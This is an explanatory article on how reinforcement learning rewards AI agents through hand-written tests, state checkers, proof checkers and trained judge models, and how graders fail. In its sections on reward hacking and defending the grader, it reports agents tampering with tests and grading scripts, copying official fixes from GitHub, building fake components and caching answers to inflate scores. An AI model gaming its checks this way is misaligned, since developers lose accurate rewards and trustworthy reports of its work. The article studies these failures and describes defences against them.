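# Learned verifiers and hand-written graders in reinforcement learning for AI agents

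## What does a verifier do when an AI agent is trained?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. Something outside the system assigns each attempt a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to train AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a shell, an editor or a browser. An agent might fix a bug in a large program, rebook a flight or search the web for an obscure fact.

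The verifier, or grader, produces the number. Some verifiers are ordinary programs that apply criteria written by people. Unit tests, for example, run software and check that it behaves as expected. Other verifiers are trained models that read the agent's work and judge it, sometimes after reasoning about it in writing.

### The training loop

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a loop that repeats throughout training: sample responses from the model, give each one a numerical score, and shift the model's parameters towards the responses with higher scores. The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing the next action. A language model is a policy because it chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. The verifier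 supplies the score. The loop does not require information about how a small change in the response would have changed that score, so almost anything that returns a number can act as the verifier, such as a shell script, a database query or a second language model.

An agent's attempt at a task is longer than a single answer. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) represents the full record of an attempt, called the trajectory, as the task prompt followed by alternating agent outputs and environment replies until the agent stops. In that set-up the only reward arrives at the end, so an agent that runs forty commands gets a single number for all of them. The update rule can stay the same as for single answers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) presents agent training as the same rule applied to a trajectory that also contains text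 returned by tools, with only the tokens that the policy wrote entering the update.

A verifier can reward only what the policy produces. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which a model earned reward only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training, learned it after some 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A denser reward, with partial credit for coming closer, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Likewise, a loophole in an all-or-nothing grader does no harm in training unless the policy exploits it. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from the starting model, partly to limit the exploitation of loopholes.

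### What a verifier can get wrong

An agent might be asked to fix a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password field blank. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar bug as an example. The agent receives the code and a bug report, edits some files and stops. The verifier then runs tests that submit an empty password and a missing one, and checks that the page refuses both. It might also check that the error message matches a fixed wording.

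A patch that blocks only those two inputs and shows the expected message passes, even though it still admits a password made of spaces. This is a false positive, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. The verifier can also reject a correct attempt, which is called a false negative. For example, a patch that refuses every bad password fails if it words the error message differently.

Precision and recall summarise such errors. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts, 40 of them right, and the tests accept 36 of the right ones and 9 of the 60 wrong ones. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are right, here 36 out of 45, or 80%. Recall is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Researchers also quote the false positive rate, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) define in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, as the share of wrong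 attempts that the verifier accepts. Here it is 9 out of 60, or 15%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but precision depends on the policy as well as the tests. Suppose tests with the same error rates grade 200 attempts to fix a harder bug, and only 20 of the attempts are right. The tests accept 18 of the right attempts and 27 of the wrong ones, so precision drops to 40%.

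A grader can reject many correct answers even if it rarely accepts a wrong one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers for mathematics answers. All three had precision above 99%, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. But recall fell to 78% on a harder set of problems, which means that more than one in five correct answers to those problems earned no reward.

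All of this assumes a standard of "right" outside the verifier, and that standard is not always obvious. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The benchmark recorded a failure, but whether that was a false negative depends on what the task's designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi make this distinction in general terms, using separate symbols for the reward the designer intends and the reward the verifier gives. Even the intended reward is a choice. A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer cares about valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

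Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, treats it as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive comes from a gap in the tests, as with the password made of spaces. In reward hacking, the agent actively uses a shortcut, such as altering the tests or finding the project's original fix online. This classification does not fit every case neatly, because a fix copied from the internet may be flawless code. Accepting it is a false positive only if the task was to work out the fix, and the final files may not show where it came from.

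Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically moves the policy, over the course of training, towards outputs that score well and serve the true objective worse, so a single lucky pass does not count. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI's *Graders*, documentation for grading tools that the company is now retiring, advises developers to compare a model's scores from the automatic grader with its scores from human experts, because a model that has hacked the grader scores well with the grader and badly with the experts. Researchers call a more trusted score like the experts', kept out of the reward, a gold label.

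### From verdict to update

The usual algorithm for turning verdicts into changes in the model is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The difficulty it addresses is that a score means little without an expectation to compare it with. A pass on a task that the policy always passes carries no news. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, typically of about the same size as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of attempts at one task and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

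advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the basic version, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so if an agent runs ten useless commands and then finds the bug, a positive advantage reinforces the useless commands too.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the login bug and the tests accept one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65. Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. (Computing the standard deviation with a divisor of seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

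Suppose the accepted attempt was the patch that still admits a password made of spaces. Its reward is still 1, the mean is still 0.125, and its advantage is still +2.65, because the formula uses only the verifier's output, not whether the patch works. If one of the other seven attempts was the sound patch with the unexpected error message, it gets −0.38, the same as the actual failures, and a single update pushes the policy towards the broken patch and away from the sound one.

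A false positive also weakens the reinforcement of correct attempts in the same group. If the tests accept one correct patch and one broken patch out of eight, each gets about +1.73, which is less than the correct patch would have received if it were the only one accepted.

The size of the push depends on how rare acceptance is. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for an accepted attempt and −√(p/(1−p)) for a rejected one, where p is the share of the group that the verifier accepts. If it accepts four of eight attempts, the values are +1 and −1. If it accepts seven, each accepted attempt gets only +0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. If all eight get the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A lone acceptance on a hard task therefore gets the largest upward push. At fixed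 error rates, an acceptance is also most likely to be mistaken on hard tasks, as the drop in precision from 80% to 40% showed.

Variants of GRPO change these numbers but still depend on the verdict, so they treat a wrong patch that passes the same as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe one variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation, which would give the lone accepted attempt +0.875 and the others −0.125. Another, DAPO, discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

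*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO raises the policy's probability of success, defined as a reward of 1, above that of the model it started from. Gupta and Joshi observe that the analysis holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO also amplifies the verifier's false positives. One mistaken verdict in one group need not do much damage, but if the policy keeps producing a flaw and the verifier keeps accepting it, each round of training makes the flaw more common in the next.

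### Kinds of grader

Human experts would make fewer of these mistakes, but there are too many answers for them to mark. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions in its reinforcement learning and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass through the set would produce more than nine million answers. Developers therefore rely on automatic graders. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts graders for software into checks that run a tool, comparisons with a reference solution, and learned evaluators. For agents in general, it helps to divide graders into more kinds and to ask where each kind gets its standard of good work.

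| Grader | What it scores | Who or what supplies the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | How the agent's code behaves when it runs | The programmers who wrote the tests |
| State checker | The state of the environment at the end, such as whether a reservation exists in the database | The task's author, who specified the correct end state |
| Answer-matching rule | Whether the final answer equals a reference answer | The author of the answer key, and the programmer who decided which forms count as equal |
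| Rubric with judge | Whether the work meets each item on a written list | Whoever wrote the list, a person or a model; a language model decides what satisfies each item |
| Scalar reward model | The whole attempt, as one number | The labels it learned from, often people's choices between pairs of responses |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Each step of the attempt | Labels on individual steps, or a prompt that lists the milestones |
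| Generative verifier | The attempt, as a written verdict, often after reasoning | Training labels, the grading prompt, and whatever standards the model absorbed earlier |

Developers often combine several of these. Anthropic's example set-up for the login bug has tests for the two password cases, automatic analysis of the code, a check that the security log recorded a blocked login, and a rubric for code quality. Someone must also write the formula that combines the scores, which means judging how much each part matters. OpenAI's documentation describes a grader that averages two scores, an approximate match on a name and an exact match on an email address, so a misspelt name lowers the score slightly and a wrong email address takes away half the marks.

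The causes of a verifier's errors also depend on where its criterion comes from. According to the reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues, a reward model that learns from human preferences compresses many different values into one number, and a policy can then earn reward through features that were only correlated with approval, such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge passes on the blind spots of its underlying model. A programmatic check is objective but narrow, and it grades only the outcome, not how the agent reached it.

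### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that can use growing computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a domain. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, and he cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as fields where researchers were slow to learn this.

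A hand-written grader is built-in knowledge of this kind. Someone has to work out that a blank password must fail, write a test for it, and then do the same for the next task. Sutton's argument seems to favour learning the verifier as well as the agent, but a learned verifier still needs labels, prompts or rubrics, and how much human engineering it saves is an open question.

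## How do hand-written tests and checkers grade an agent?

Most tests that grade coding agents were first written for ordinary software maintenance. A programmer fixed a bug and wrote a few tests to make sure it stayed fixed. A company that trains agents can later put the bug back, give the agent the original complaint, and use the programmer's tests to compute the reward. Masud and colleagues recommend using rewards from running the code as the main signal wherever tests exist. These rewards are easy to produce in very large numbers, but the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every fix an agent might try.

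### From a pull request to a task

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team turned pull requests into tasks with almost no human attention to any single one. A pull request is a proposed change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many pull requests link to an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The team collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, dropped those that were very large or had no tests, favoured those linked to an issue, and kept about a million.

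A language model splits each change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which holds the accompanying tests. A building agent then receives the project as it stood before the fix, with the test patch added. It installs the project's dependencies inside a container, an isolated set-up that other machines can reproduce exactly. It also writes a script, 28 lines on average, that runs the tests and exits with a code for success or failure, which is used as the reward during training.

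The pipeline accepts a script only if it fails on the old version of the project and passes on the fixed one. For the login bug, a test that submits an empty password must fail on the old page, which lets the user in, and pass on the fixed one. If the script gives the wrong result on either version, the building agent sees the result and tries again. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

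An agent building a grader can cheat on this check too, by writing a script that searches the source files for a line of the official fix. Such a script separates the two versions perfectly without running any code, but it would reject a correct fix written differently. The pipeline therefore has a language model read each script and reject those that only match text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that separated the versions in 85.00% of cases, but only 77.81% also passed this review. Without the review, some defective graders would have been used in training.

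The full run produced 807,693 tasks from almost 53,000 projects. People and models contributed different parts:

| Part of the task | What people did | What models or programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Users and programmers wrote the issue or, for about 90,000 tasks, the pull request's title and description | Nothing further |
| Reference fix | The project's programmers wrote it | A model separated it from the tests |
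| Tests | The project's programmers usually wrote them | The building agent wrote new ones where the originals had no simple way to run |
| Container and script | The Qwen Team designed the tools and the loop | The building agent did the work for each task |
| Acceptance | The Qwen Team set the rule and decided what counts as a fake script | A program ran both versions, and a model read the script |

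Even a "hand-written" grader may contain tests that no person wrote. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents set up the environments, created the tests and also wrote the task descriptions, turning 6 million pull requests into 100,000 tasks.

Rewards made this way can improve an agent. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on their tasks, and its score on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a benchmark of issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to 42%. But the acceptance rule shows only that the tests distinguish the broken version of a program from the one its programmers wrote, and an agent will usually write a version that differs from both. The Qwen Team acknowledges in *The Verification Horizon* that the rule does not guarantee that the tests match the task description.

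### Checking records instead of code

An agent that rebooks a flight leaves no program to test, but it does leave changed records. A state checker inspects those records. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) builds each such task from a starting state, a user's request and a list of conditions that code can evaluate. For the flight, the conditions might be that the new reservation exists, that the old one is gone and that the customer paid once. Each condition *v* is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the verdict is their product:

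verdict = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_J

One missed condition makes the whole attempt a failure. The pipeline first checks the conditions that describe the target state against the starting state. It regenerates or revises any that already hold, because an agent could otherwise earn credit for them by doing nothing. Software tests are similarly required to fail before the fix.

Some state checkers compute the right answer themselves. In *I-PTC* (2026), the checker for a restaurant search filters the simulated listings by criteria such as cuisine, distance and waiting time, then compares the result with the agent's answer. It ignores the agent's code and the order of its tool calls, so any method that produces the right answer earns full credit.

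Someone still has to build the simulated database and the tools that change it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) avoids this work by having a language model infer from the agent's tool calls what a database would now contain. A second model judges the inferred state against the end state specified for the scenario. However, the method loses the main advantage of a state checker, which is that the record of what happened does not depend on a model's judgment.

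### Proof checkers

Unit tests check a program on some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes a specification alongside the code. The specification for a list search might require that the returned position holds the value sought and that no earlier position does. A verifier breaks the specification into proof obligations, statements that must hold for the program to be correct, and tries to prove each one automatically. It usually needs hints, called proof annotations, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats.

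This is the strictest kind of hand-written grader, and a pass-or-fail reward based on it teaches little when success is rare. A GRPO group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, even if one attempt was a single step from a complete proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit for the obligations that an attempt does prove. They sort obligations into five categories, such as postconditions (what must hold when the function finishes) and safety (for example, never reading past the end of a list). The score for category *c*, and the overall obligation ratio Ω, are:

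r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

Here N_c is the number of obligations the task requires in category c, e_c is the number of failures the verifier reports, and w_c is the category's weight. The sums cover only categories that occur in the task. When the model has to write code, postconditions have weight 1 and safety has weight 0.5. If an attempt proves two of three postconditions and both safety obligations, then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. The environment fixes N_c before the attempt starts, so the model cannot raise its score by setting itself easier obligations.

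The agent could still try to cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. An integrity audit checks for both. A complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2 on top of Ω. Altering the specification forfeits the bonus and loses 1 point, and assuming an obligation loses 3. An honest partial proof therefore always scores at least as well as a dishonest complete one.

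Ma and colleagues tested the reward on DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs. In the harder of two tasks, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was given only the specification and had to write both the code and its proof. Before training, it succeeded on 66.1% of held-out problems. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and the graded reward raised it to 93.5%. In the other task, where only the annotations were missing, the two rewards led to similar success rates, 75.2% and 76.7%.

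The reward formula may not account for all of the 22.5-point gap on the harder task. In both runs, a second model, trained only to write annotations, tried to finish the proof of every submission. The pass-or-fail run used a helper trained with pass-or-fail rewards, so the helpers differed too. But the formula is still the likelier cause of most of the gap, because the graded reward reached 88.7% without a helper. All the trained figures are also somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint on the held-out problems.

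A formal verifier checks a program only against its specification, so it can accept a wrong program if the specification is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny tasks derived from ordinary programming problems, and the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that gain came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problem. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results are not directly comparable because both the tasks and the training changed, but the first overstated what the model had learned.

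Writing a good specification takes skilled human work. Tan cites a project to formalise a recent theorem, in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of one key intermediate result into a form that a proof checker could read. For everyday software, a successful proof also doesn't guarantee that the product works. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent had to prove a small model of the behaviour an issue required and also fix the real project. After training, the proofs succeeded in up to 89.9% of held-out attempts, but at best 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests.

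### Tests that do not match the instruction

A test can require something that the instruction never mentions, such as the exact wording of a login page's error message. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in their review of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from real projects. One task asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instruction and reported its folder name, "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the original programmers' fix happened to remove ".app". After the reviewers added this detail to the instruction, all five systems they compared solved the task, which none had solved before.

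They repaired or withdrew 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the tests required something the instruction didn't state, in 15 the instruction and the tests contradicted each other, and in 34 the tests were too weak. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading set-up. Many of the repairs to this group only narrowed which tests ran, and some may never have changed a verdict.

The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. They never rewrote a test to fit an instruction. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task using only the new text. At the same rate per task, reviewing all of SWE-Universe would take about 446,000 hours, more than 200 years of full-time work for one person.

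The Qwen Team therefore uses a language model as the reviewer. This agentic judge enters the task's container, reads the files and tests, runs commands, and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. *The Verification Horizon* compares its verdicts with human annotations. On matching, the judge had the best balance of precision and recall when it was also given worked examples and the reference fix. Its precision was 75.93% and its recall 87.23%, so about one in four of its positive verdicts disagreed with the annotators. On clarity, its precision was 100% and its recall 83.12%. Matching is harder to judge because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

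Even an imperfect filter seems to help. Training on the tasks that the judge approved gave better results than training without the filter on two of three software benchmarks, and similar results on the third. The Qwen Team also found that tasks an agent never solved were much more likely to be defective, so such a task may be defective rather than hard.

Weak tests cause the opposite error, a wrong patch that passes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this is possible. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same range of inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix passed the tests in 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the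 stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. The attacker had seen the tests and part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally would not. Without that part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A patch that differs from the reference may also be a legitimate alternative. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates with part of the fix visible fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

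Rajan also checked 873 attempts by an agent that nobody had asked to cheat. The attempts had all passed their tests, and other researchers had used them to fine-tune an open coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference on a case that the issue described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. Combining its verdicts with those of a second model gives estimates from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. One of the wrong fixes loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded.

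More tests should close such gaps, but writing them automatically is hard. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the bad patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches this particular error. Dan and colleagues withdrew 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests were too weak rather than write new tests. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from their repaired benchmark. These counts don't measure how much such leaks harm training.

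### What the final state leaves out

Tests for software tasks normally run only on the files that the agent leaves behind, so they cannot distinguish a copied fix from an original one. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, one frontier model copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The model evidently could have solved many of them without copying, so a copied answer does not prove a lack of ability, but the test results alone do not show which tasks it could have solved itself.

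The Qwen Team looked for shortcuts of this kind in the records of an agent's attempts. It had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then labelled each trajectory, with these results:

| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | | 59.99% |
| Retrieving the solution or part of it | 4.32% | 72.34% |
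| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the patch around the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the grading set-up | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Retrieving a solution was the only behaviour associated with a clearly higher pass rate, and by these figures it accounts for about 5% of all passes. Its correlation with passing is weak (0.054, where 1 is perfect), and the comparison does not show that retrieval caused the difference, since solutions may be easier to find for some kinds of task. The low pass rates for tampering fit the Qwen Team's view that its earlier precautions had removed much of the benefit of tampering, but agents may also tamper more when they are already failing. Precautions in the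 environment did not stop agents from searching for answers, and the Qwen Team then monitored their behaviour during training.

State checkers can also miss mistakes that the agent later undoes. If an agent deletes a customer's record by mistake and then recreates it, a check at the end won't detect the error. *Learning What to Change* (2026) saves a copy of all the stored data after every tool call, so that the grader can detect changes that the agent later overwrote.

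### Defending the grader

A test-based grader has to run code the agent wrote, and that code may interfere with the grading. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. Their benchmark has 69 tasks. Each task is a series of 5 to 15 requests on the same growing project, with separate grading after each request.

The grader works on a copy of the project in a separate container, where it rebuilds the program from source and ignores any compiled version the agent left behind. It runs the rebuilt program under a restricted user account that cannot read the expected answers or write the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by stopping the tests from running.

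Hiding the tests does little when the official test suite is public, because the agent may have memorised it. For these tasks, Zeng and colleagues also use altered versions of the tests with new expected results. When the task is to make code faster, the grader generates new inputs each time. An early grader reused its inputs, so a submission that stored earlier answers appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original code, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

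Expert engineers reviewed every task twice. Among other things, they checked that each requirement that affects the score appears in the instruction or in a document the instruction cites, such as a programming language's official specification. The developers also attacked their own graders and added a check after each attack that worked.

Grading an agent's work in a separate container has caught cheating. In the study by Dan and colleagues, some agents that could not download a software component built a fake one outside the patch they submitted. Their work passed in the container where they had built the fake but failed in a clean one. A fake inside the patch would be copied into the clean container too, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

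Training tests a grader harder than a benchmark does, because the policy keeps changing and practises on the same environments for weeks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of agents in 147 environments, describes audits of the training records every one to three days. Over the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. In 60 environments, some form of the reference answer had leaked to the agents, most often through feedback or error messages. In response, the developers kept reference answers outside the agents' workspace and copied hidden tests in only at grading time.

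When developers blocked one way of getting the answer, agents often found another. After the developers of one set of software tasks removed later changes from the project histories, agents fetched the code or the official fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Setting up the tasks required downloads, so the developers could not switch off the network entirely. They built access rules that tighten after set-up and before the agent's first command.

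Rules like these cover only the ways of cheating that someone has thought of or already seen. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training agents that work through a command line, adds audits of finished trajectories. The audits use fixed rules and a language model with a rubric to check for leaked fixes, access to hidden tests and altered grading scripts. The developers exclude confirmed cases from training and use what they find to write new blocking rules, so protecting their hand-written tests now depends partly on a model's judgment.

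## How does a trained model judge whether the work is correct?

A learned verifier gets its standard of good work from examples. In the oldest design still in common use, people read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and a model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of such models in training language models to around 2022. Newer verifiers answer a yes-or-no question about the work, or write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

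### A score learned from preferences

A scalar reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next token. Its training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If two patches for the login bug score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that a person would choose the first patch. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first patch and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected choice changes the model more.

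Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so a score on its own does not show whether a patch works. The arbitrary zero point does not affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. But when all eight attempts at the login bug fail, unit tests give the policy nothing to learn from, while a scalar reward model still gives eight different scores, and GRPO reinforces the failures that score highest. Reinforcing them helps if they are closer to a real fix, but does harm if they only look better.

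If attempts are labelled right or wrong, developers can train a classifier instead. The model outputs the probability that an attempt is right, and training pushes this towards 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones. The labels can come from an answer key or a test run, so people don't have to compare responses. The score has a fixed meaning, but the model still produces it without writing intermediate steps.

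### Yes or No as a score

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the language model's ability to write. They showed it a problem, an attempted solution and the question of whether the answer was correct, and trained it to produce "Yes" or "No" as the next token. A language model gives every possible token a probability before it chooses one, and the verifier's score comes from those probabilities. A common formula is:

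score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.72 and "No" has 0.18, the score is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.10, which belongs to other tokens. Zhang and colleagues used P(Yes) alone, which would give 0.72. Either number is more useful than the bare word because it can rank two attempts that would both get a "Yes". *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as a prevalent way to grade coding agents, and SWE-RM, a reward model for such agents, uses it.

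The same model can also learn to solve the problems it grades. When Zhang and colleagues added correct solutions to the training data, verification improved on every task they tried, although adding too many made it worse. Learning to verify with written reasoning also made the model better at solving problems. Without written reasoning, the Yes-or-No verifier did about as well as an ordinary classifier, or slightly better.

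### Reasoning before the verdict

In one test problem, a verifier trained to write out a check before scoring caught an error that a trained classifier missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month and to a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The attempted solution overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier first worked out the price of the bundle, found the error and gave a score of 0.0015.

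Training that verifier required many written checks, known as rationales. Keeping only the model-written rationales that reach the right verdict is a weak filter, because random guessing gets half the verdicts right. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.0 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution while writing the rationale. They kept the rationales that reached the right verdict, then removed the reference from the training examples so that the verifier would learn to work without one. The model wrote all the rationales, but filtering them required knowing which solutions were correct.

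A rationale can contain a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 of them for each solution and averaged the scores. If four rationales lead to scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.65. One faulty rationale changes the average but doesn't determine it. An ordinary classifier gives the same score every time it reads the same solution, so averaging repeated scores would change nothing.

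In tests of the verifiers, a model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the solution with the highest verifier score became its answer. This raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems that the verifier had not trained on, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%.

The models in these experiments are long out of date. Much of the gain also came from having any trained verifier. In abstract algebra, an ordinary classifier raised the share of problems solved from 37.9% to 50%, and the reasoning verifier raised it to 53.5%. Zhang and colleagues used the verifiers only to choose among finished solutions, and left using them as a training reward to future work.

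### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

A judge trained on rationales learns to imitate them, including their mistakes. Newer judges are trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. It reads the work, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. A simple rule rewards it if the verdict matches a label, so nobody has to supply the reasoning. *JURIST* (2026), for example, trains small judges of computer code with a reward that depends only on whether they select the right candidate.

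Training a judge still requires labels. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of responses in which they knew, or could presume, which was better. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, the worse response answered a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, it had the wrong final answer. They trained Llama models on these pairs with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. The 70-billion-parameter judge's score on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, scored 68.9%.

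Those scores count a verdict as right only if the judge reaches it with the two responses in both orders, because judges often favour a response based on its position. On another benchmark, swapping the responses changed the verdict of an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 44.1% of pairs. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 28.7%.

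Scoring each response separately prevents the order of the responses from affecting the verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a second kind of judge that gives one response a score from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the better response of a pair got the higher score. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%. The best judge of the same size that compared responses side by side picked the better one in both orders for 43.9% of pairs. Separate scores also suit GRPO, which needs a score for every attempt.

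Reinforcement learning can improve a judge far more than imitation does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing to agree with a larger judge. Before training, the two agreed on 60.0% of story pairs. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

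However, the more accurate judge did not always train the higher-rated policy. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges to give a verdict without reasoning. These judges agreed with the larger judge less often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the policies they trained reached a higher peak rating from the larger judge than those trained with reasoning judges. The larger judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning, so the comparison may have favoured judges like it. A different model preferred the stories from policies trained without a reasoning judge in only 42 of 80 pairs.

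#### Judging an agent's whole record

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the record of a coding agent's attempt and judge whether the agent had fixed the issue. The training labels came from unit tests. The model outputs one verdict for the whole attempt, with an explanation, whereas a process reward model would score each step.

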